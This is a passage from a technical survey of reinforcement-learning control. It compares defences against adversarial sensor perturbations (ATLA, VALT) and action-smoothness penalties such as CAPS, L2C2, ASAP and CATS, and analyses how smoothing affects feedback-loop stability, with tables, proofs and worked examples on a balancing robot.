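| ATLA, LSTM | 1,224 | 3,219 | 716 | 2,485 |
| ATLA, LSTM and penalty | 1,772 | 3,239 | 3,765 | 4,806 |

Combining all three gave the best results on every robot. Adding an LSTM to PPO without adversarial training did not make it robust, and its worst scores were −513 on Ant and −886 on HalfCheetah. Without memory, ATLA did worse than the penalty on all four robots, although the paper's text claims that it did better on Hopper and Walker2d. It was furthest behind on Ant, whose 111 state variables give the adversary many more ways to interfere. On Hopper, no value of the penalty weight $\kappa$ matched the best ATLA policies under attack, and the largest value reduced the undisturbed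 reward to 1,436.

### Defences and attacks in 2025 and 2026

Training two networks in turn needs about twice as many simulated steps. Nakanishi and colleagues avoid this by deriving the adversary from the policy's own value estimates. The adversary's value is the negative of the policy's, so a second value function is unnecessary. Their method, VALT, also has a softer adversary than ATLA. VALT-EPS sends the worst reading only part of the time and random permitted readings otherwise, while VALT-SOFT favours harmful readings without always choosing the worst. Both build on soft actor-critic (SAC). On HalfCheetah, both were trained for one million steps, compared with ten million for ATLA.

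Nakanishi and colleagues compared ten training methods on four robots and ran eight attacks on each policy. The next table gives the lowest average reward for six of the methods. In this comparison, ATLA and VALT also use the 2020 penalty, except on Walker2d.

| Training | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with penalty | 2,839 | 1,528 | 281 | 3,196 |
| ATLA | 3,504 | 1,806 | 2,359 | 2,408 |
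| SAC | −51 | 2,979 | 337 | −1,953 |
| SAC with penalty | 2,026 | 2,947 | 5,180 | 68 |
| VALT-EPS | 4,647 | 3,212 | 3,442 | 1,487 |
| VALT-SOFT | 3,584 | 2,986 | 4,981 | 2,757 |

VALT had the best worst-case score on HalfCheetah and Hopper, but the penalty from 2020 still had the best score with SAC on Walker2d and with PPO on Ant. The choice of underlying algorithm mattered as much as the defence. On Hopper, plain SAC with no defence was more robust than any of the PPO policies, so Hopper is a poor test for comparing SAC defences. The protection also lowered the score without an attack on HalfCheetah, where VALT-EPS earned 6,027 and plain SAC 10,985.

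The Walker2d result for PPO with the penalty depended almost entirely on which attacks were in the test. The policy scored 4,097 under robust Sarsa and 4,101 under an adversary trained with PPO, close to its undisturbed score of 4,323. Under two adversaries trained with SAC, it scored 293 and 281. If Nakanishi and colleagues had left those two out, this policy's worst-case score would have been the highest of the five based on PPO instead of the lowest. The scores are averages over twenty runs of one policy per method. They vary a lot between runs, so small differences in the table mean little, but the drop from about 4,100 to under 300 is large.

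A fair test therefore requires training several kinds of adversary against the finished policy and reporting its lowest score. Even then, as with RARL, a high score may only mean that the attacks were too weak.

Other recent work questions whether a limit $\varepsilon$ on each variable covers the attacks that matter. For policies that act on images, *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the best defences based on diffusion models, a type of generative network, can withstand a restricted attack even when $\varepsilon$ is large. The paper proposes an attack that also uses a diffusion model. The value bound covers only readings in the set $B(s)$ that the designer chose for training, and an attacker has no reason to stay within that set.

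## Penalties that make similar states lead to similar actions

Zhang and colleagues penalised sharp reactions to false readings because an adversary could exploit them. Most later work on smooth policies has a more ordinary motive. Even when nobody interferes with the sensors, learned policies often send commands that jump back and forth many times a second, which overheats motors, wears out parts and wastes power. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the training objective:

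$$J(\pi) \;-\; \lambda\,\mathbb E_s\big[\,D\big(\pi(s),\,\pi(\tilde s)\big)\big] .$$

Here $J$ is the ordinary reward objective, $D$ measures the difference between two actions, and the weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The designer treats the state $\tilde s$ as similar to $s$. The methods in this section differ mainly in the choice of $\tilde s$.

### The worst state nearby, a random one, or the next one

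Shen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*, choose the worst state in a small ball. Their method, SR²L, uses the penalty

$$\mathbb E_s\Big[\max_{\|\tilde s - s\| \le \varepsilon} D\big(\pi(\cdot\,|\,s),\,\pi(\cdot\,|\,\tilde s)\big)\Big] ,$$

where $D$ is the average of the Kullback-Leibler divergences in the two orders. For a policy with Gaussian actions, this becomes the squared change in the average action divided by the variance, which is almost the penalty that Zhang and colleagues derived from their bound on lost return. Shen and colleagues had a different reason for it. Physical systems mostly change smoothly from state to state, so a good policy should too, and training should need less data if it searches only among smooth policies.

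The search for the worst state takes ten gradient steps from a random point in the ball. The experiments trained ten policies per task with TRPO, and the penalty raised the average reward on all four simulated robots. On two robots, the experiments also added errors to the readings, and reward fell more slowly with the penalty than without it. The adversarial errors came from the same kind of search as the penalty, so the test gives little evidence about stronger attacks. The experiments also did not measure whether the commands became smoother.

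Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to stop the motors of a quadrotor drone from oscillating. Their method, CAPS, has two penalties, each with its own weight:

$$L_T = \|\pi(s_t) - \pi(s_{t+1})\| , \qquad L_S = \|\pi(s_t) - \pi(\bar s)\| \ \text{ with } \ \bar s \sim \mathcal N(s_t, \sigma) .$$

The temporal penalty $L_T$ compares the actions at successive states. The spatial penalty $L_S$ compares the action at the current state with the action at a random point around it, at a distance set by the expected sensor noise. Sampling one random point takes much less computation than searching for the worst one, but it limits only the average change in action. Mysore and colleagues expected the temporal penalty to be enough when the simulator is accurate, and the spatial penalty to help when the real machine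 differs from the simulator.

Designers often put a smoothness term in the reward instead. That term influences the policy only through an estimated value function, which may be wrong, whereas CAPS differentiates the action difference directly.

Policies can oscillate even on trivial problems. In one test, the action was added to the current position, so the ideal action equaled the remaining distance to the target. The algorithm TD3 learned a policy close to an on-off switch, which kept overshooting the target. With the CAPS penalties, it learned nearly the ideal linear relationship between distance and action.

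### The smoothness score

Mysore and colleagues also defined the measure that most later papers use. They split the sequence of commands into its frequency components and compute

$$Sm = \frac{2}{n f_s}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_i f_i ,$$

where $M_i$ is the amplitude of the component with frequency $f_i$, $n$ is the number of components and $f_s$ is the number of commands per second. A constant command scores zero. A component at 20 cycles per second adds ten times as much as one of the same amplitude at 2, so lower scores mean smoother commands. Halving every command also halves the score, so a policy can improve its score simply by doing less.

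CAPS lowered the score in all sixteen combinations of four simulated tasks and four algorithms. The average reward fell for three of the algorithms on a pendulum task, because the policies reached the goal more slowly. It rose for all four on Ant, though rewards there varied widely between runs.

Mysore and colleagues then trained policies in simulation and flew them on a real drone. They compared these policies with a hand-tuned classical controller (PID) and with the best policy from Neuroflight, an earlier project that had tried to get smooth commands by carefully designing the reward.

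| Controller | Tracking error in flight (degrees/s) | Current (amps) | Score × 1,000 in simulation | Score × 1,000 in flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.29 | 0.4 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 3.23 | 4.3 |
| PPO, temporal penalty | 7.82 | 7.59 | 0.056 | 1.10 |
| PPO, spatial penalty | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.021 | 0.37 |
| PPO, both (CAPS) | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.021 | 0.16 |

With both penalties, the drone drew 79% less current than with Neuroflight, but its tracking error was almost twice as large. All ten CAPS policies were fit to fly, whereas most Neuroflight policies were not. With only one of the penalties, commands were 18 to 20 times rougher in flight than in simulation, compared with about eight times rougher with both.

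*Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites the CAPS experiments as evidence that temporal smoothness matters more than spatial smoothness. The drone results do not support this, because the spatial penalty alone produced smoother commands than the temporal one, although tracking was poor.

Filtering the motor commands, which might seem simpler than adding a penalty, changes how the drone responds in a way that was absent from training. When Mysore and colleagues added filters to a trained policy on their toy problem, two caused small overshoots and oscillations, and a third made the policy lose control altogether.

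### Why too much smoothing costs reward

The balancing robot illustrates what a designer gives up by penalising changes in command. Suppose its motors are exact, so the tilt follows $x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t + u_t$, and it starts at a tilt of 1 degree. The policy is $u_t = -kx_t$, and the designer chooses $k$ to minimise the sum of the squared tilts plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared changes in command, $(u_{t+1}-u_t)^2$.

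| Weight $\lambda$ | Best $k$ | Total squared tilt | Total squared change in command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 1.0 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 1.8 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.28 | 6.2 | 0.004 |

The first increase in $\lambda$ cuts the change in command by 96% and raises the squared tilt by 79%. The second removes most of the remaining change and more than triples the squared tilt. As $\lambda$ grows further, $k$ approaches 0.2. At that value the motors exactly hold the current tilt, so the command stays constant and the robot never gets upright.

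*L2C2* (Kobayashi, 2022) reports the same problem in simulation. CAPS cut the reward for swinging up a pendulum from 650 to 240, since the task requires an abrupt switch from swinging to balancing. On Ant, the reward fell from 2,724 to 911. The command changed by only 0.002 per step, compared with 0.635 without a penalty, so the robot had almost stopped acting. Kobayashi used the settings from the official CAPS code without tuning them for these tasks, so the results show how much a poorly chosen weight can hurt performance, and CAPS might do better with tuning.

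Smoothing can also reduce reward by limiting exploration. If the penalty is strong from the beginning, training may never produce an energetic gait, even when that gait would add more reward than the penalty subtracts.

### Neighbourhoods scaled by the last movement

Kobayashi blamed the losses on the way CAPS applies the same strength of smoothing everywhere. In the L2C2 method, the similar state depends on how far the plant has just moved. If it went from $s$ to $s'$, each variable of the similar state is

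$$\tilde s_i = s_i + u_i\,(s'_i - s_i), \qquad u_i \text{ uniform between } -1 \text{ and } 1 .$$

If a tilt has just gone from 2.0 to 1.5 degrees, L2C2 samples between 1.5 and 2.5. The designer doesn't have to choose a distance for each task, and the policy can still act differently outside this range. L2C2 also divides the penalty by the distance from the current state $s$, so it smooths most strongly near $s$. A second penalty smooths the value function in the same way.

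Under the formula, a variable that did not change during the last step has a range of zero width, so the penalty does not reduce the policy's sensitivity to that variable.

On four noisy simulated tasks with 18 runs each, L2C2 earned clearly more reward than the unpenalised policy on Hopper and the same or slightly more on the other three. The commands became only a little smoother. Their average change per step fell by 11% on the pendulum, 27% on a reaching task and 16% on Ant, but rose on Hopper.

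Four years later, Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, reported that the original L2C2 hardly smooths at all. They found three faults in how it was implemented:

- The distance is the largest of the $|u_i|$. With 30 state variables this averages 0.97, so nearly every sample counts as distant and gets close to the minimum weight. They raise the distance to a power that depends on the number of variables, which restores the intended average weight.
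- L2C2 measures the difference between actions with the Hellinger distance, which cannot exceed 1. When two actions are already very different, the penalty is nearly flat and its gradient vanishes, just where smoothing is most needed. They use a form of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which has no upper limit.
- A Lipschitz constant is a maximum, but L2C2 averages the penalty over the data, which lets a few very steep places survive. They replace the average with $T \log \sum_i e^{\ell_i/T}$, where $\ell_i$ is the weighted penalty at one data point and $T$ is the average penalty. This gives the largest penalties the most influence.

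In tests on three tasks with two algorithms and 20 runs each, the corrected version smoothed the commands in all six cases and raised the return in all but one. Correcting one fault at a time helped little. On Ant, where the reward is for speed, stronger smoothing lowered the return.

Kobayashi and Yamanaka suggest that the good results in earlier papers came indirectly, from smoothing the value function. Kobayashi's 2022 test does not support this, because the commands were just as smooth without the value penalty.

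They also trained policies for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, and gave the real robot the same sequence of velocity commands ten times. At the end of training, the corrected penalty gave about the same tracking error as no penalty, with lower joint speeds and torques and less mechanical work. When they doubled the sideways speed and removed the pauses between commands, the robot fell over without the penalty and kept walking with it. The training reward included smoothness terms in both cases, so the penalty provided benefits beyond what those terms had achieved.

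Several humanoid robot projects use a simplified version of L2C2 that uses one random number for all variables, a constant weight, and the squared difference between average actions. In the benchmark tests, it smoothed the commands moderately in most cases. On the Go2, its results got worse between the middle and the end of training.

### Penalties on the slope, and networks that limit it

If the similar state moves ever closer to $s$, the penalty becomes one on the policy's slope. Lipschitz-constrained policies (LCP) use

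$$\big\|\nabla_s \log \pi(a\,|\,s)\big\|^2 ,$$

the squared gradient, with respect to the state, of the log-probability of the action. This needs no choice of neighbourhood, but training has to compute second derivatives, which takes longer. A policy can also be flat at a point and steep a short distance away. Kobayashi and Yamanaka give this as the reason why LCP made commands rougher on a double pendulum with one of their algorithms, where the sensor noise reached beyond the flat part.

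LipsNet changes the network instead of the loss. It computes the slope of its output at the current state, then rescales the output so that the slope matches a learned coefficient. Training penalises large coefficients, but because the coefficient can depend on the state, the policy can stay sensitive where the task requires it. The robot must compute the slope at every step while running, which can be too slow for a small onboard computer. Its successor, LipsNet++, filters the observations by frequency and limits the slope with a penalty during training. All these methods learn how sensitive the policy should be, whereas some other networks have a proven upper limit on their Lipschitz constant.

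### Similar states from recorded transitions

The 2024 paper on gradient-based regularisation introduced Grad-CAPS, which replaces the temporal penalty of CAPS with

$$L_T = \left\| \frac{\Delta_t - \Delta_{t-1}}{\epsilon + \tanh(\Delta_t + \Delta_{t-1})} \right\|^2 , \qquad \Delta_t = a_{t+1} - a_t .$$

$\Delta_t$ is the change in the action from one step to the next, and the numerator is the change in that change. CAPS penalizes every step of a motor command that rises steadily through 1, 2 and 3, but Grad-CAPS does not penalize it at all. If the command goes 0, 1, 0, the numerator is −2 and the denominator is the small constant $\epsilon$, so the penalty is very large. The policy can therefore move fast as long as it does not zigzag. Training needs three successive actions, so the learner must store more data than usual.

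Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, combined this temporal penalty with a new spatial one. They object that CAPS and L2C2 invent their similar states, which may include states that the robot could never reach. Their method, ASAP, treats two states as similar if both can follow the same previous state. A second output of the network, $\pi_P$, learns to predict the next action from the previous state, and the spatial penalty is

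$$L_S = \big\|\pi(s_t) - \pi_P(s_{t-1})\big\|^2 .$$

Training holds $\pi_P$ fixed while it adjusts the policy with this penalty, and holds the policy fixed while it adjusts $\pi_P$. Because $\pi_P(s_{t-1})$ approximates the average action over all the states that could have followed $s_{t-1}$, the penalty pulls each action towards that average.

Kwak and Hwang assume that the next state depends on the state, the action and a noise term no larger than $\sigma_\xi$, and that it changes by at most $K_\xi$ times any change in the noise. They prove that two states that can follow the same state and action are then at most $2K_\xi\sigma_\xi$ apart. In a simulator with no random noise, only one state can follow a given state and action, so the proven neighbourhood is a single point. The similar states in training then differ because the policy chose different actions, which the proof does not cover.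 Kwak and Hwang acknowledge that heavy noise makes the neighbourhood too large to be useful.

On six simulated tasks, ASAP lowered the smoothness score by an average of 43.3% with PPO and 27.9% with SAC, and had the highest return on three tasks with each. An experiment on Hopper and Walker2d isolated the effect of the spatial penalty by varying it while keeping the Grad-CAPS penalty. Adding ASAP's spatial penalty lowered the score by a further 30.9%, compared with 15.1% for that of CAPS and 4.9% for that of L2C2. Adding ASAP to LipsNet lowered the score by about half on both robots, so changing the network and changing the loss can be complementary.

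In a more detailed simulator, a robot arm's average distance from its target fell from 0.90 to 0.62 cm. On a cube-lifting task, the commands became much smoother and the average return hardly changed, but its standard deviation doubled. Kwak and Hwang think smoothing limited exploration in some runs, so the policies in those runs never learned the task properly.

### A penalty on the next state alone

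Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, drop the spatial penalty. Their method, CATS, keeps only a squared version of the temporal penalty in CAPS, with a weight that rises in a straight line from zero to $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal L(\pi) = \mathcal L_{RL}(\pi) + \frac{k}{K}\,\lambda\,L_T, \qquad L_T = \mathbb E\,\|\mu(s) - \mu(s')\|^2 .$$

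Here $\mathcal L_{RL}$ is the algorithm's usual loss, $k$ is the number of steps completed out of $K$, $\mu$ is the average action, and $s'$ is the state that followed $s$. The policy first learns to do the task and then to do it smoothly.

To see why anyone would want a spatial penalty as well, let $J$ be the matrix of slopes of the policy at the current reading, and suppose the sensor adds an error $\epsilon$. In continuous time, the command then changes at a rate of at most

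$$\Big\|\frac{da}{dt}\Big\| \;\le\; \Big\|J\,\frac{ds}{dt}\Big\| + \|J\|\,\Big\|\frac{d\epsilon}{dt}\Big\| .$$

The temporal penalty reduces the first term, which depends only on the policy's slope in the direction the robot is moving. Noise can point in any direction, so the second term depends on the steepest slope. If a robot drives straight ahead and its policy reacts sharply to sideways position, the temporal penalty is zero, but a little sideways noise shakes the steering. A spatial penalty flattens the policy in every direction, including those where the task needs a strong response.

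Ahn and colleagues prove that the temporal penalty nevertheless has some spatial effect. Suppose $u$ and $v$ are two states drawn independently from those that can precede the same state $s'$, and let $L_S$ be the average of $\|\mu(u)-\mu(v)\|^2$ over such pairs and over all $s'$. Then

$$L_S \le 2L_T .$$

For the proof, fix $s'$ and let $\bar\mu$ be the average of $\mu(u)$ over the states that can precede it. The squared distance to any fixed point splits into the spread around the average and the distance of the average from that point:

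$$\mathbb E\,\|\mu(u) - \mu(s')\|^2 = \mathbb E\,\|\mu(u) - \bar\mu\|^2 + \|\bar\mu - \mu(s')\|^2 .$$

For two independent draws, $\mathbb E\,\|\mu(u) - \mu(v)\|^2$ is exactly twice the spread, $2\,\mathbb E\,\|\mu(u)-\bar\mu\|^2$. Substituting this gives

$$\mathbb E\,\|\mu(u) - \mu(s')\|^2 = \tfrac12\,\mathbb E\,\|\mu(u) - \mu(v)\|^2 + \|\bar\mu - \mu(s')\|^2 .$$

The last term cannot be negative, and averaging over $s'$ gives the result. If two states both lead to $s'$ and each has an action close to the action at $s'$, their actions must be close to each other. The bound can be exact. For example, if two equally likely predecessors have actions 0 and 2 and the action at $s'$ is 1, the temporal penalty is 1 and $L_S$ is 2.

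The theorem covers only states that share a successor, which may not be the states that a noisy sensor confuses. If the balancing robot follows $u = -x$ with no randomness, each tilt has exactly one predecessor. $L_S$ is then zero, as it is for almost every other $k$, and the bound does not limit how sharply the policy reacts. Random actions during training give each tilt several possible predecessors, so Ahn and colleagues hypothesize that nearby states usually share possible successors. The bound is also an average over the states visited in training, so the policy may still react sharply in rare states or to readings that only a faulty sensor would produce.

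Their measurements support the hypothesis on most of the tasks they tried. They recorded 10,000 episodes per policy and grouped transitions that ended in nearly the same state. On Hopper with PPO, the average squared difference between the starting actions in a group fell from 0.384 to 0.006. Under random noise, CATS policies were about as insensitive as several policies trained with spatial penalties, except on LunarLander with SAC. Adding noise to $s'$ in the penalty made policies less sensitive on LunarLander and Pendulum but also lowered their return.

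### How the methods compare

Ahn and colleagues compared CATS with five other methods on five simulated tasks, using both PPO and SAC, with ten training runs for each combination. The table gives the average return, then the smoothness score, for the three walking robots.

| Task | No penalty | CAPS | ASAP | LipsNet++ | CATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, PPO | 1,411 / 1.46 | 1,873 / 1.22 | 2,807 / 1.11 | 2,297 / 0.27 | 2,973 / 0.13 |
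| Hopper, PPO | 2,658 / 1.16 | 2,440 / 0.47 | 2,780 / 0.44 | 1,878 / 0.54 | 3,002 / 0.22 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 3,510 / 1.68 | 3,626 / 0.51 | 3,754 / 0.49 | 2,344 / 0.99 | 4,071 / 0.41 |
| Ant, SAC | 3,656 / 2.29 | 3,482 / 2.26 | 3,588 / 1.38 | 4,283 / 2.26 | 4,251 / 0.56 |
| Hopper, SAC | 2,656 / 1.51 | 2,856 / 1.24 | 3,014 / 0.66 | 2,570 / 0.89 | 3,046 / 0.26 |
| Walker2d, SAC | 4,189 / 1.27 | 4,651 / 1.18 | 4,466 / 0.80 | 4,419 / 1.09 | 4,714 / 0.42 |

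CATS lowered the score by an average of 63.2% over all ten combinations, with reductions ranging from 7% on LunarLander with PPO to 91% on Ant with PPO. The average return with CATS was never below that of the unpenalised policy, though most of the differences are within the uncertainty of ten runs. L2C2 again had little effect, and in six of the ten combinations its score was higher than with no penalty.

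Kwak and Hwang, who wrote the ASAP paper, also helped develop CATS, so one group developed both methods and ran the comparison. The group tuned only CATS and LipsNet++ on these tasks, choosing the smoothest setting that kept the return close to the unpenalised level, and took the other methods' settings from the ASAP paper. Kobayashi and Yamanaka's corrected L2C2 is not in the comparison, and their own tests include neither ASAP nor CATS. Scores from different papers cannot be used to compare the methods, because they differ widely even for the same baseline. For SAC with no penalty on Pendulum, Mysore and colleagues report 0.009, Kwak and Hwang 0.42, and Ahn and colleagues 0.98.

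The group's comparison of CAPS's temporal and spatial penalties at equal smoothness is a fairer test of the main idea. On Hopper and Walker2d, the two penalties gave similar returns under moderate smoothing, but the temporal penalty kept substantially more of the return under strong smoothing.

Raising the penalty's weight during training also matters. On Ant with SAC, the unpenalised policy had a return of 3,656. A constant weight of $\lambda$ lowered this to 2,572, and a constant weight of half that lowered it to 3,129, whereas the rising weight raised it to 4,251. The half weight and the rising weight had the same average over training, so the difference between them must come from the timing.

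Ahn and colleagues tested the trained policies with noisy observations on Hopper and Walker2d only. The noise was random, and its limit ranged from 0.1 to 0.5 of each variable's normal standard deviation. CATS had a higher return and a lower score than the unpenalised policy at every noise level. On Hopper with SAC at the highest level, its return was 1,846, against 1,114 for the unpenalised policy. But the noise had raised its score from 0.26 to 1.43, almost the level of the unpenalised policy without noise. On Walker2d with PPO, CAPS produced smoother commands than CATS once the limit reached 0.3, which suggests that a spatial penalty still helps when the noise is large. None of these tests used an adversary, and Zhang and colleagues had found that errors chosen by an adversary can do far more harm to a Hopper policy than random errors of the same size.

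In training time, CATS added 19.8% on Walker2d with PPO, the smallest increase among the methods. It also has only one setting to tune.

The group then trained policies for a Franka robot arm in simulation and ran the best policy from each method on the real arm. The two tasks were holding the gripper near a target for one second and putting a cube down in the right place.

| Method | Within 10 cm, simulation | Within 10 cm, real arm | Within 5 cm, real arm | Cube placed, real arm |
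|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 3 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 4 of 10 |
| CAPS | 100% | 18 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 6 of 10 |
| CATS | 100% | 26 of 36 | 6 of 36 | 5 of 10 |

The plain PPO policy shook so much on the real arm that the gripper could not stay near the target. Both penalties stopped most of the shaking, and on the reaching task CAPS had a slightly lower smoothness score than CATS. With ten attempts per method, the results for the cube are too close to tell the methods apart. The arm was still inaccurate even when the commands were smooth. The CATS policy got within 5 cm of the target every time in simulation, but in only one attempt in six on the real arm.

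## What a smooth policy does and does not guarantee in a feedback loop

The smoothing penalties limit how much one action changes when the observation changes. The loop's stability also depends on the plant, which a penalty on the policy does not account for. On some plants, a smoother policy makes the loop more fragile.

### The balancing robot with a quarter of the sensitivity

With $k = 1$, the balancing robot stays upright for any motor error $|d| < 0.8$. Suppose a smoothness penalty lowers $k$ to 0.25, cutting the policy's Lipschitz constant to a quarter of its previous value. Without motor error, the robot still rights itself, but its tilt shrinks by 5% per step instead of 80%.

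As $k$ falls from 1 to 0.25, the gain from an unpredicted push to the command, $k/(k-0.2)$, rises from 1.25 to 5. The small-gain test therefore allows $|d|$ only up to 0.2. If the motors deliver 75% of each command, the tilt grows by about 1% a step and the robot falls, whereas with $k = 1$ it would recover easily.

Now suppose that the motors are exact but the sensor is wrong by $e_t$. The tilt follows

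$$x_{t+1} = (1.2 - k)\,x_t - k\,e_t .$$

A constant error $e$ makes the tilt settle at $k/(k-0.2)$ times $e$, which is $1.25e$ for $k = 1$ and $5e$ for the smoother policy with $k = 0.25$. When the error first appears, the smoother policy changes its command by only $0.25e$, compared with $e$ for the other policy, but it corrects so weakly that the tilt grows much larger before settling. Holding the tilt at $5e$ takes a steady command of $e$, four times the $0.25e$ that the other policy uses to hold its tilt at $1.25e$.

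The next table adds two other plants. The worst state error is the largest state error that a sensor error of at most $e$ can cause when the plant starts upright.

| Growth factor of the plant | Policy | Factor in the loop | Worst state error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | $k = 1$ | 0.2 | $1.25e$ |
| 1.2 | $k = 0.25$ | 0.95 | $5e$ |
| 1.26 | $k = 1$ | 0.26 | $1.35e$ |
| 1.26 | $k = 0.25$ | 1.01 | no limit |
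| 0.8 | $k = 1$ | −0.2 | $1.25e$ |
| 0.8 | $k = 0.25$ | 0.55 | $0.56e$ |

If the growth factor is 1.26 instead of 1.2, only the smoother policy fails. If it is 0.8, the plant settles by itself, and the smoother policy's worst error is less than half the other policy's. In that case, sensor error would not affect the plant if the policy did nothing, but the plant would recover more slowly from a push.

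Smoothness has some advantages even on the unstable robot. With $k = 0.25$, the loop stays stable if the motors are up to 8.8 times too strong, compared with 2.2 times for $k = 1$. The loop also tolerates a delay of four steps, whereas a one-step delay brings the loop with $k = 1$ to the edge of instability. So the smoother policy is safer when corrections are late or too strong, but more dangerous when they are too weak.

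### An unstable plant sets a minimum sensitivity

Take any policy without memory, linear or not, with Lipschitz constant $L$, on a plant $x_{t+1} = a x_t + u_t$ with $a > 1$. Start two runs from different states $x$ and $x'$. After one step they are at least

$$(a - L)\,|x - x'|$$

apart, because the plant multiplies the distance by $a$ and the policy can reduce it by at most $L\,|x - x'|$. If $L$ is below $a - 1$, the distance grows exponentially, so at most one of the two runs can stay bounded. The balancing robot therefore needs a policy with $L$ of at least 0.2, however it was trained. A network built to stay below that limit is certain to fail.

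With more states, the minimum can be much higher. Suppose a plant's tilt depends on its tilt ten steps earlier, $x_{t+1} = 6.19\,x_{t-9} + u_t$, so that without control it grows by a factor of about 1.2 per step. A linear policy that uses the last ten tilts must respond to the oldest with a gain above 5.19. If the delay is twenty steps and the growth rate is the same, the gain must exceed 37. *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems* (2023) describes a class of plants that are hard to learn to stabilise, and notes that the entries of their stabilising gains also grow exponentially.

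An unstable plant also limits how well any controller can suppress sensor errors. On the balancing robot, the gain from sensor error to tilt equals the gain from unpredicted push to command, so no linear controller can bring it below 1.2 either. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?*, studied such a limit for a pole on a cart when a camera sees only the lower part of the pole. If the linearised plant has one unstable growth factor $p$ and one unstable zero $q$ (a number that depends on which point of the pole the camera tracks), every stabilising linear controller amplifies some sensor error by at least

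$$\left|\frac{pq - 1}{p - q}\right| .$$

For their simulated pole, this is about 2.1 if the camera tracks a point nine tenths of the way up and 3.9 if the point is seven tenths of the way up. Xu and colleagues tested reinforcement learning controllers and H-infinity controllers designed from an estimated model. When more of the pole was hidden, both types needed more data, performed worse, and were harmed more by sensor noise.

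Designers can therefore smooth a policy too little or too much. In *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024) trained policies to swing up a pendulum and hold it upright. A policy with its Lipschitz constant limited to 4 earned a reward of −157, compared with −153 for an unconstrained network. With a delay of 0.1 seconds or a small attack on the observations, only the limited policy kept the pendulum up. Lower limits generally made policies more robust, but a limit of 3 hurt performance. Barbara and colleagues attribute the drop in performance to the task's optimal policy, which switches abruptly between opposite torques.

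### Conditions under which smoothness protects the loop

A bound on the policy's response to an error does not by itself make the loop robust, as Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations*, point out. They prove a closed-loop guarantee for a policy that imitates an optimal expert. The expert must stabilise the plant, the plant must respond to states and commands at a limited rate, and the discount must be close enough to 1. If the policy has a Lipschitz constant of at most $\alpha$, differs from the expert by at most $\varepsilon$ within a distance $r$ of the target, and receives readings wrong by at most $\zeta$, the condition is

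$$\alpha\zeta + \varepsilon \;\le\; c\,r .$$

The constant $c$ depends on the plant and on how strongly the expert corrects errors. When the condition holds, the state stays in the region and ends up near the target.

Suppose the balancing robot's expert is $u = -x$. The imitator's loop is $x_{t+1} = 0.2\,x_t$ plus an error of at most $\alpha\zeta + \varepsilon$, so the robot stays within $r$ if this bound is at most $0.8r$. If $\alpha$ is below 1, the policy can't copy the expert exactly, and $\varepsilon$ is at least $(1-\alpha)\,r$. Lowering $\alpha$ by 0.1 reduces $\alpha\zeta$ by $0.1\zeta$ but raises $\varepsilon$ by $0.1r$. Since sensor errors are normally much smaller than the region, making the policy less sensitive than the expert increases the total error bound. With a perfect sensor, the condition fails once $\alpha$ drops below 0.2, the minimum sensitivity found above.

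Al Makdah and colleagues tested the trade-off on a simple vehicle model whose expert has a Lipschitz constant of 0.51. A policy with its Lipschitz constant limited to 1 copied the expert exactly. A policy limited to 0.1 tracked the path poorly, but sensor errors barely worsened its tracking. They found the same pattern on a two-wheeled robot. Errors don't grow exponentially in either plant without control, so these tests could not show the danger of smoothing a policy below a minimum sensitivity.

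### Nearby runs that drift apart

For a trained network on a complicated plant, an engineer can measure whether small differences grow. The maximal Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which two very close runs separate:

$$\lambda_1 = \lim_{t\to\infty}\;\lim_{\hat s_0 \to s_0}\;\frac1t \ln \frac{|s_t - \hat s_t|}{|s_0 - \hat s_0|} .$$

For the balancing robot, the Lyapunov exponent is the logarithm of the factor in the loop, which is −1.61 for $k = 1$ and −0.05 for $k = 0.25$. At a growth factor of 1.26, the exponent for the smoother policy, $k = 0.25$, is 0.01. A loop is chaotic when its exponent is positive but its state stays within a limited region.

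*Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Young and Pugeault, 2024) estimated these exponents on seven simulated tasks for SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3, which trains its policy inside a learned model of the environment. SAC and TD3 had negative exponents on three simple tasks. On the four walking and running tasks, all three algorithms had positive exponents despite high rewards. In one example, changing a walker's initial torso angle by 0.0005 degrees made the runs diverge visibly after about 50 steps, and the total reward varied considerably.

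They then modified Dreamer V3 to penalize variance among three predicted futures. This penalty acts on the states of the loop, whereas CAPS and its successors act on the actions.

| Task | Exponent, Dreamer V3 | Exponent, with penalty | Reward, Dreamer V3 | Reward, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointmass | 0.033 | −0.028 | 870 | 881 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 0.015 | 0.024 | 781 | 866 |
| Walker Stand | 0.169 | 0.065 | 973 | 962 |
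| Walker Walk | 0.161 | 0.141 | 949 | 951 |
| Cheetah Run | 0.034 | 0.028 | 738 | 675 |

The penalty lowered the exponent on six of the seven tasks, but the exponent became negative only on Pointmass. On Walker Stand, a small difference doubled about every 11 steps instead of every four. With noisy observations, policies trained with the penalty earned more reward than plain Dreamer V3 on four of the six tasks tested and about the same on the other two.

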